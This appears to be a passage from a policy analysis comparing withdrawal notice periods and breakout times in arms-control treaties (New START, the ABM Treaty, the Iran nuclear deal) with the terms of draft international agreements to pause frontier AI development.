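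Russia had little need for a longer warning. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors to defend its territory. If each had destroyed a warhead, they would have stopped about 3% of the 1,550 that Russia could then deploy. A defense that could stop a full Russian attack would have taken decades to build, if it was possible at all, and Russia could have watched the construction.

The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal, including a manoeuvrable glider that Russia first deployed in December 2019. The United States gained a small missile defence against North Korea but lost limits on Russian weapons that it had spent years negotiating. Whether that was a good trade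 is still disputed, but the six months' notice had little effect on the result.

### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, according to *FACTBOX* (2026) from the Russian state news agency TASS. The two governments used the whole extension in 2021, so both knew from then on that the treaty would end on 5 February 2026. Either could have left earlier on three months' notice.

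Neither the United States nor Russia gave notice to leave New START, but verification broke down long before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume in the almost six years before expiry. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, blaming Western sanctions, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation, which the treaty had no procedure for. Data exchanges stopped too, though both governments said they still observed the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). A country that suspends its participation this way avoids any notice period.

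Each side has about 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. (The treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead, so the deployed total can exceed its limit of 1,550.) The other 2,300 or so could be added to existing missiles and bombers. TASS calls them breakout potential and notes that the treaty didn't count them. Analysts generally expect loading to take days or weeks for bombers, months for missile submarines, and a year or more for land-based missiles. If loading the whole force takes roughly 12 months, the ratio is 0.25 for the three-month notice period and 5 for the five years in which both sides knew the end date.

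In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump preferred to have experts work on a new treaty that "can last long into the future", according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's build-up. Russia replied that a new treaty should then cover Britain and France too. Fox News cites a projection that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

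Just after New START expired, there were reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Lewis and Stein (2026) mention it in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast on arms control, with some scepticism about what the talks could produce. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not in dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had just blamed the United States for wanting to keep the option of using its reserve warheads, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, but they announced no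 new limits.

So far neither side seems to have gained much. Experts whom NPR consulted in February did not expect an immediate arms race, though they thought one could develop over time. But without data exchanges or inspections, nobody outside the two governments can easily check whether either has begun loading its reserve. Both have also lost information. Over 15 years they had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of nuclear weapons.

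### What the ratios can and cannot tell

| Agreement | Warning | Time needed to build or restart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 24 months | 41 to 49 months for a battleship | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Test moratorium | 2 days | 238 days for the US to resume atmospheric tests | Under 0.01 |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | 25 months to the first interceptor | 0.24 |
| New START, by notice (unused) | 3 months | About 12 months to load reserve warheads | 0.25 |
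| New START, by expiry | 60 months | About 12 months to load reserve warheads | 5 |

In all three cases where a government chose to leave, it gave less notice than the time needed to build or restart, and leaving never brought a decisive advantage. These cases do not show that short notice is enough for AI, because I-beams and warheads do not help anyone make the next batch faster. A navy that started a battleship a year late finished it about a year late, but a power that starts a takeoff late falls further behind in capability as its rival's AI speeds up research.

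The exit condition depends on the total time from the warning to the finished product, so the ratio can also mislead when building is quick. On the earlier estimates, a power that cheated halfway through an 18-month takeoff would need less than three months to finish. Six months' notice, copied from the ABM Treaty, would be at least twice that, a much better ratio than 0.24. Yet the other side would have less than nine months in total, while Russia had 31 months between the American notice and the first interceptor.

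Four endings are also a small sample, and it includes only treaties that governments chose to sign. By Fearon's reasoning about enforcement, governments are likely to agree to limit the weapons for which they could survive a rival's exit. Where they thought a sudden exit would be fatal, they probably never signed a treaty. In the nuclear cases, both sides also had the protection of being able to retaliate throughout.

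None of the four agreements had a notice period based on an estimate of how long a breakout would take, although negotiators used such an estimate to set the 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Countries did not always leave because they were tempted to overtake the other party. The United States left the ABM Treaty over missiles in countries that had never signed it, and declined to prolong New START's limits largely because of China. The Soviet Union cited France, though perhaps as an excuse. If that pattern carries over, a third country's progress might threaten an AI pause between the United States and China more than progress by either signatory would.

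### How most treaties arrange an exit

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a wider sample of treaties, drawn at random from the United Nations register in economics, the environment, human rights and security. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on treaty design, reports that the typical agreement has a fixed term. More than 80% of the economic agreements have one, and just over half of the environmental ones do. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) finds that 70% of the sample allow withdrawal and 19% have escape clauses, which typically excuse a party from some duty in special circumstances. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no fixed term, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

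Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains fixed terms by governments' uncertainty about how a deal will turn out. She predicts that fixed terms will be more common when the future is more uncertain and governments dislike risk more, and less common when they are more burdensome to use. Her data support these predictions. In an invented example, two countries sign a treaty worth 1 a year to each. After five years, circumstances will change so that one gets 5 a year and the other loses 3, and neither knows in advance which it will be. Under a permanent treaty, the unlucky country will want to break its word. If the treaty expires after five years, the two can divide the total of 2 again so that each gets 1. Expected gains are the same under both treaties, but the fixed term removes the risk and the reason to cheat. If the burden of renegotiating outweighs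 the benefit of removing the risk for each country, they will prefer the permanent treaty.

For this reason, Koremenos (2019) argues that under certain common conditions a limited duration makes a commitment credible. This supports a fixed term for a pause on AI, but for a different reason from the one tested so far. In the example, the term ends when the parties need a new division of the gains, and a few months without a treaty do no lasting harm, whereas in an AI race those months could be the danger period.

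*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that a right to leave insures a government against changed circumstances, while a long notice period keeps other governments from leaving suddenly to take advantage of it. According to Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Koremenos finds longer notice periods where governments are tempted to cheat, and longer waiting periods, during which nobody may give notice, where governments doubt that they or others will stay committed. The Paris climate agreement requires three years of waiting and then a year's notice. The United States gave notice as soon as it could, left, rejoined, and later gave notice again.

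The most direct figures come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which collects the notice periods of 86 agreements. Finke calculates that four months would be at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of the agreements require at least that much notice. New START's three months were short by this standard. That is odd if governments choose longer notice where they are most tempted to cheat, since few treaties tempt them more than nuclear ones. Perhaps governments insist on a quick way out when their survival is at stake, and rely on inspection to deter cheating. An AI agreement that copied its exit clause from arms control would also let governments leave quickly.

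If a treaty has no exit clause, the default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 54 lets parties leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all parties. Article 56 presumes that parties may not leave a treaty that has no provision for leaving, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a party must give at least 12 months' notice. A pause agreement that didn't mention its end would therefore be permanent by default. Article 62 allows a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely case for AI is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, though negotiators who had discussed outsiders could hardly call that unforeseen.

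The Convention also lets a government revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but revoked it the next year after a South African court ruled against the government for not asking parliament first. A notice period can thus give a country's courts time to stop a hasty withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day left to wait. Many governments have never accepted the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Drafters can rule out such a claim by requiring a full new notice period after every revocation.

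The default rules can delay a state that wants to leave a treaty because the other side cheated. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. But Article 65 normally requires that party to give notice and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If one side broke out halfway through an 18-month takeoff, the breakout could be over before the three months ended. The United States and China might also disagree about which rules applied, because China is a party to the Convention, while the United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rule on breaches, so the drafters of a pause could release the victim from its obligations on the day it reports the cheating.

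## The Iran nuclear deal and its one-year breakout time

In July 2015 Iran agreed the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, accepting limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They therefore started from the one-year target and worked back to the number of centrifuges Iran could run.

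Nuclear experts use "breakout time" in a narrower sense than the one used for AI so far, to mean the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb takes longer. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) cites former American officials who estimated that the extra work would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment that the whole effort would take about two. One untested bomb would not give Iran a decisive advantage. But the later steps are easier to hide than a large enrichment plant, so the uranium is the best thing to measure.

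### How the limits produced a year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb needs a concentration of about 90%. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas at great speed, and engineers measure their effort in separative work units, or SWU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. Starting from natural uranium, that takes about 5,000 SWU, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. So

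breakout time in years = SWU still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU each performs in a year).

Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, performs between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, 9,000 of them would take six to seven months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium, and 5,060 would take almost 12 months.

A stockpile of enriched uranium shortens the time needed to make weapons-grade uranium because most of the enrichment work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment the ratio is four to one, and about 90% of the work is done. By the standard formula for separative work, about 60% is done at 3.67% enrichment, a level suitable for power stations.

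| | Before the 2013 interim deal | Under the 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | More than 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% |
| Low-enriched stockpile | Enough for about six bombs | 300 kg, less than one bomb's worth |
| Official breakout time | 2 to 3 months | About 12 months |

With that much low-enriched uranium in 2013, Iran had only the last 40% of the enrichment work left to do. That is 2,000 SWU, or about two and a half months for 10,000 centrifuges. This estimate falls within the official range, though it omits both the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment and the time saved by using Iran's 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%.

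The 300 kg stockpile allowed under the deal was uranium gas, about two thirds uranium by weight, and held roughly 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is 30% of the amount needed for a bomb, and 60% of the work of enriching it was already done, so starting from the stockpile would save 18% of the total work. The remaining 4,100 SWU would take 5,060 machines 10 months at the higher rate and 13 months at the lower. The official figure of 12 months falls between the two.

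Negotiators could trade these quantities against each other, allowing a larger stockpile in exchange for fewer centrifuges, but they could not settle every assumption behind the breakout estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* puts the breakout time from 2016 to 2019 at eight months. American officials had assumed that Iran would not reinstall during a breakout the roughly 1,000 advanced centrifuges it had dismantled and stored. The institute points out that Iran reinstalled them fairly quickly once the deal began to fail. Its criticism seems right, since a government racing for a bomb would be unlikely to leave its best centrifuges in storage.

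Critics also worried about undeclared centrifuges. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), written before the final deal, warned that inspectors might be unable to verify that Iran had none. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would be more likely to use secret plants if it tried to build a bomb. A purely secret effort would start with fewer centrifuges and less material, so it would take longer. The one-year figure was therefore a fair estimate for the plants inspectors could see, but other monitoring was needed to cover secret ones.

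### What the year was for

Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, so they could expect to notice a breakout at a declared plant quickly. The other parties then needed time to respond. A government that suspected a serious breach could start a dispute procedure, which lasted about 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. It could then notify the UN Security Council. Under the Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after that unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

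Because that vote was on keeping the sanctions lifted, any permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution, and they would return automatically. Russia or China could veto a resolution to impose sanctions, but neither could block their return this way.

The procedure took about 65 days, so a one-year breakout time left roughly ten months for sanctions to work or for governments to prepare a military strike. A four-month breakout time would leave less than two months. If it were four weeks, Iran would break out before the procedure was half over. An AI agreement with a fixed procedure for responding to cheating would have the same problem if the time available to respond shrank, as it does in Gan's model of a pause.

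### Limits that lapsed on different dates

The main limits ran from 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had cut back its programme.

| Commitment | Length | Due to lapse |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | 15 years | January 2031 |
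| No enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| No nuclear weapons | Permanent | Never |

The Security Council resolution was due to end sooner, on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took legal effect. The provision for automatically restoring sanctions would end with it.

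Critics called these expiry dates "sunsets" and objected that Iran would eventually be able to shorten its breakout time without breaking any rule. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) saw Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment, which the Associated Press had obtained, and estimated that breakout time would be four months by year 13. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that a four-week breakout would take 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity. According to the center's timeline of the deal, Iran's newest centrifuge designs have up to 17 times the output of the old ones, so fewer than 4,000 of them would be enough, and Iran was already running more centrifuges than that.

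Defenders answered that without a deal, Iran would have been free to expand its nuclear program at once. In *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny*, the Arms Control Association also called it misleading to give the agreement a single end date, since some provisions were permanent. It expected limits on advanced centrifuges to keep Iran's total capacity level in years 11 to 13, which contradicts the institute's four-month estimate. The institute worked from the plan itself but had to rate machines with a short operating record, so its estimate could be off by some months. Neither side disputed that breakout time would fall sharply after year 15.

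The two sides disagreed more deeply about what the time was for. The other governments wrote in the preface to the deal that they hoped years of compliance would make them confident that Iran's purposes were peaceful. Technology would not make a bomb less valuable to Iran by 2031, much like the lasting prize in the earlier examples. A finite term could therefore work only if Iran's politics or its relations with its neighbours changed. The defenders thought 15 years gave that a reasonable chance. They had also arranged for monitoring to continue after the caps expired, though monitoring helps less when a breakout takes weeks.

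### Broken long before it ran out

The United States withdrew on 8 May 2018, 28 months into the ten-year limit on centrifuges. The deal had no notice period, and American sanctions returned in two stages, after 90 and 180 days. Trump cited the expiry dates as one reason for withdrawing, although the first major one was more than seven years away. The expiry dates thus helped undermine the deal years before they arrived, by giving a new government a reason to reject what its predecessor had signed.

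Iran kept to the limits for another year, hoping the remaining parties would make up for the lost trade. From May 2019 it began exceeding them in steps, telling the IAEA about each one in advance. By June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. The Arms Control Association interpreted the steps as pressure for sanctions relief, and American officials saw no work on a weapon. Breakout time had fallen by at least half without Iran breaking out, because it measures what a country could do, regardless of what it has decided to do.

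Iran later produced uranium enriched to 60%, a level that takes more than 95% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of this uranium. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal had allowed could have turned part of that stock into enough material for one bomb in under three weeks, and Iran had many more machines by then. The one-year breakout time was gone more than five years before the deal would have let Iran enrich uranium above 3.67%.

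Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). *Američke obavještajne službe tvrde*, a Bosnian news report from Avaz, says the first American intelligence assessments put the setback at only a few months. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. They have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

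Britain, France and Germany then had to decide whether to restore the sanctions before the Security Council resolution expired. They had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and let it drag on for more than five years. On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to restore the sanctions would lapse, they notified the Council, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful, and on 18 October Iran declared the agreement over. The mechanism worked as drafted, since Iran's allies could not block it, but the governments entitled to use it waited until Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade.

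### No inspectors and no estimate

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. During a pause in the spring, the United States and Iran argued over how long limits on Iran's enrichment should last, a question the 2015 deal had raised. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching for 20 years and Iran offered five, according to Geo News' *Key highlights of 14-point memo negotiated between US and Iran* (2026). Officials expected a compromise of at least 12 years, with 15 a likely figure. Washington also wanted every Iranian violation to lengthen the ban.

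A clause that postpones the end of the limits after each violation would be new. It would discourage small violations but do little to deter a full breakout, since a country about to build a bomb does not expect to comply until the limits expire.

A June memorandum provided for 60 days of talks, which the parties could extend, and Iran agreed to at least dilute its highly enriched uranium, as Jackson and Slattery (2026) report in *US official says parties can still walk away from Iran deal*. The ceasefire collapsed in July. American officials believed Iran had moved at least some centrifuges into a deep tunnel complex they call Pickaxe Mountain but had made no significant move to restart the programme, according to Mint's *Tehran's Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei open to pursue nuclear weapon?*.

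In November the IAEA still could not verify the location of the 440.9 kg or of another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran refused to allow regular inspections while it was under threat of attack. Calculating breakout time requires the size of the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges, and outsiders now know neither. If the 60% uranium survived, it could be enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

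The Iran case is evidence about what happens when a party withdraws from a deal, rather than when the deal expires. Only the UN resolution came near its planned end, and nobody can know whether Iran would have raced for a bomb in 2031 or settled for a larger civilian programme. The case shows that a long breakout time gives the other side time to act but does not ensure that it will. The United States and its partners had years to revive the deal or agree on another, but did neither.

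### Counting chips instead of centrifuges

A proposal posted on an internet forum shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 would design an AI pause the same way. It would set the limit by how long a well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to a dangerous one, which its author defines as AI that can improve itself without human help or that makes biological attacks feasible. Most proposals instead freeze AI at today's level or ban training runs above a certain size.

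The target is a breakout time of at least two to three years, to allow for error. If the true breakout time were a third of the estimate, a planned three years would leave one year, while a planned one year would leave four months. The author thinks fully self-improving AI is one or two years away, so a freeze alone would miss the target, and the proposal would also delete some existing models, including GPT-6.

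The proposal likens AI chips to enriched uranium, and the machines that print the chips to centrifuges. The comparison works well for controlling supply. Centrifuge parts have Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers, whereas one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced printing machines, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. An estimate of breakout time, however, should treat chips as the centrifuges, because they do the computing that produces a more capable model, and existing models as the stockpile of enriched uranium.

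| Uranium | AI | Can inspectors measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of centrifuges | Number of chips | Largely, though many are already in private hands |
| SWU per centrifuge | Efficiency of the algorithms | No |
| Stockpile and its enrichment | Permitted models and their abilities | Only if nobody hides a copy |
| 25 kg of uranium-235 | The dangerous level of ability | No agreed test |

The first difficulty is that AI, unlike uranium, speeds up its own production. In Gan's scenario, a power that started takeoff with a fixed number of chips would need about 32 months to finish, which meets the proposal's target. If both powers ran at full speed for six months before agreeing to freeze their chips, it would need about 17 months. If they ran for a year, it would need about seven, roughly two years less than with no delay.

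Chip limits also add less time than centrifuge limits do. Halving the centrifuges doubles the time needed for the same work, but under Gan's square-root rule for research speed, halving the chips would lengthen those 32 months only to about 45.

Algorithms are harder to handle. The IAEA had more than a decade of data on the IR-1, and the United States reportedly ran a set of the machines itself to check the estimates. Nobody can inspect a better training method that exists only in a few researchers' heads. If such methods made every chip twice as useful in a year, the number of permitted chips would have to halve to keep breakout time the same. The proposal would let an authority tighten the limits, and even order the deletion of a permitted model, when a new method leaks. A government would find it much harder to accept limits that could tighten at any time, on an estimate its rival might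 dispute, than limits like Iran's, which were due to loosen on a timetable both sides knew in advance.

Deleting the best private AI models would undo no more than the last few months of progress, because models that anyone can download are so close behind. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy perfectly, and a single surviving copy would preserve even those months. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they still lost track of 440.9 kg once they had to leave, but they have no comparable way to prove that a government kept no copy of a file. A hidden model still needs chips to run on and to train its successor, so an accurate count of the chips would limit how fast its owner could use it.

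## The terms chosen in draft AI agreements

The Iran negotiators started from a breakout time and worked back to the limits. Most people who have drafted AI agreements instead asked how long safety research would need. Their answers range from six months to several decades.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk launched xAI that July. Because the letter was not binding, it needed no terms for withdrawal.

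In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown to gain an extra year or two, with companies coordinating first and governments following. Such a slowdown can last no longer than the companies' lead over China, which Epoch AI puts at about seven months on average. If the lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible by 2028, the companies could gain that time without China's consent. With today's lead, a slowdown of more than about seven months would need an agreement with Beijing.

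Three more detailed drafts try to say what such an agreement would contain.

### A halt with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban is stricter than a freeze, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, since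 better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration. They expect the halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, another country or company would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A halt of decades therefore needs nearly every country to take part, so the coalition would offer security and access to chips to countries that join and impose sanctions on those that don't.

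A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help assure the others that it won't go on to build dangerous AI. One of the drafters has admitted having little confidence in the details, which negotiators would surely rework, but the principle behind the notice period is clearer than its length. In the exit condition, notice protects the other side by giving it time to restart its own programme. MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built by anyone with today's methods would probably kill everyone, so a second programme would only add to the danger. The countries that stay would instead use the year to make sure that the leaver cannot build superintelligence.

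*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states in its preamble the fear that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Two governments that fully believed this would hardly need inspectors, because neither would gain anything by breaking the treaty to build it. The treaty's inspections and its one-year notice period for withdrawal matter when one government believes the preamble and the other signs for different reasons, or when a new leader doesn't believe it.

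The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a close precedent for these terms. It also lasts indefinitely and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, and a party at war cannot leave until the war ends. As Finke notes, no state with nuclear weapons has signed it. MIRI needs the two countries with the most AI to accept such strict terms, but the states that accepted them in the 2017 treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up.

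MIRI's treaty would have unlimited duration, but the coalition could change its training thresholds after it took effect. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to be involved in changes so that the treaty can be revised quickly. On paper, this combines a long commitment with a short revision delay, though two members can deadlock.

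### Five years to decide how it ends

Finke's proposal, written at ETH Zürich, binds less and for a shorter time. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some outsiders much less able to build frontier AI do not, and that the agreement caps the compute used to train any one AI. AI would still improve under the cap, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

The agreement would end after five years. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it lapse. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what to restrict.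 Finke's cap, however, would apply from the first day, and only the conditions for lifting it would come later. Five years under the cap would also show how well safety research goes when the frontier moves slowly.

What happens by default when a term ends may matter more than how long the term lasts. Under Finke's terms, a deadlock at year five ends the agreement, so a government that wants to race can reject every condition the organisation proposes. Under MIRI's treaty, a deadlock leaves the limits in force, so a government that wants to keep them only has to refuse to lift them. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions. This would stop a small country from blocking the others, but it would not settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing, since any workable subset would include both.

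### Ten years with a stop halfway

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, written as a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to slow superintelligence down because nobody can prevent it forever.

In the story the United States and China reach agreement in 2029. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they raise the ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate in both countries. In 2035 they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and spend five years using it to work on safety. Development towards superintelligence restarts in 2040.

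Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, gives the reasons for choosing a decade or so. Arms treaties tend to collapse, and a longer deal is more likely to. Each country might have hidden some chips, and the team calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to win. Chips and algorithms improve every year, and once a university's computers can train dangerous AI, no inspector can find every site. Waiting also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might prevent. The year 2040 is only a guess at when researchers will be sure that advanced AI does what people intend. Waiting until 2100 for superintelligence itself would be acceptable, according to the post, if trustworthy AI advised it.

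Plan A also makes leaving expensive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its co-authors, explains that the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, neither country could defend its sites so close to the other, so each would destroy them as it left. Both would be left with small reserves of chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

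In the exit condition, *n* + *b*′ > *r*, MIRI and Finke set the notice period *n*. Plan A aims to lengthen *b*′, the breakout time of a country that has prepared to leave. Under Gan's square-root rule, a country that lost 99% of its chips would do research at a tenth of its former speed, so a three-month breakout would take 30 months if it could not replace the chips. The plan depends on both sides destroying billions of dollars' worth of equipment during a crisis, and on Mongolia and Canada accepting data centres meant to be easy targets.

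| Proposal | What it binds | How long | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | At least 6 months | Nothing |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, chips, research towards superintelligence | Unlimited, perhaps decades | 12 months' notice and assurances |
| Finke | Compute used to train one AI | 5 years, then 2 more if agreed | 4 months' notice and extraordinary events |
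| Plan A | All AI chips and the abilities of new AI | About 10 years, ending when AI is safe | Losing data centres built near the rival |
| Amodei | The pace of frontier companies | An extra year or two | Nothing at first |

### A year's notice or four months

MIRI's 12 months is a minimum, because the countries that stay in the agreement need at least that long to make sure a country that leaves cannot build dangerous AI. Finke's four months is a maximum, based on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind has bought enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and has started constructing a building to house them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that had to wait longer than that could lose its lead before it was free to respond.

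Write *F* for the time the remaining parties need to protect themselves from the leaver, and *C* for the time before an outsider draws level. A notice period satisfies both worries when

*F* ≤ *n* ≤ *C*.

If *F* is 12 months and *C* is four, no notice period protects against both an outsider and a signatory that withdraws. A year's notice keeps the signatories bound for eight months after the outsider's site opens, while four months' notice is too short to protect the others from the one withdrawing.

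Both numbers can change. If the outsider needs 12 months to build, as in the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site, MIRI's one-year notice is just short enough, provided the signatories learn of the site on the day construction starts. If their spies take three months to notice it, the signatories have only nine months left. With a four-month build they would have one month, so even Finke's notice would be too long. But the outsider must also train a model once the data centre is finished, and a three-month training run would raise Finke's ceiling from four months to seven.

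*F* depends on what the other parties do when one leaves. If they restart their own programmes, the exit condition determines *F*. In the earlier example, any notice longer than one month was enough, so Finke's notice period is longer than necessary. If they instead take away the leaver's means of building AI, *F* rises to a year. The two drafts therefore conflict only if one agreement has to serve both purposes. It might have to, because some signatories would fear their rival and others the technology.

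MIRI's draft keeps chips away from the outsider, which raises *C*. Finke's four-month notice period assumes that signatories can't reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. But if chips get past the controls and an outsider will catch up in month 24, a signatory that wants to be out by then has to give notice by month 12 under MIRI's draft and by month 20 under Finke's. MIRI's terms would therefore force a government to decide to leave based on a forecast a year ahead.

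Drafters could avoid the choice by letting the parties respond to an outsider without leaving. The naval treaty of 1936 did this with its limit on guns after Japan stayed out. An AI agreement could raise everyone's training cap by a set amount once inspectors confirmed that an outsider had reached it, and still require a year's notice to leave for any other reason. The United States and China would stay level with each other and ahead of the outsider. But the outsider's progress would determine when the cap rose, and the parties might raise it past a level that any of them thought safe. MIRI would be unlikely to accept that. Locks on chips could also shorten *F* if the other signatories could switch off the hardware of a party that left, though Finke assumes that no such locks exist.

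### Ending on a date or on a finding

A calendar term is easy to check, and governments have often agreed to one. Finke compares it with other ways of ending the limits, using four tests: accuracy (whether the limits end when the risk has fallen), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that they have ended), sovereignty (whether governments keep control of their own decisions), and precedent (whether past treaties have worked that way).

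| What ends or relaxes the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
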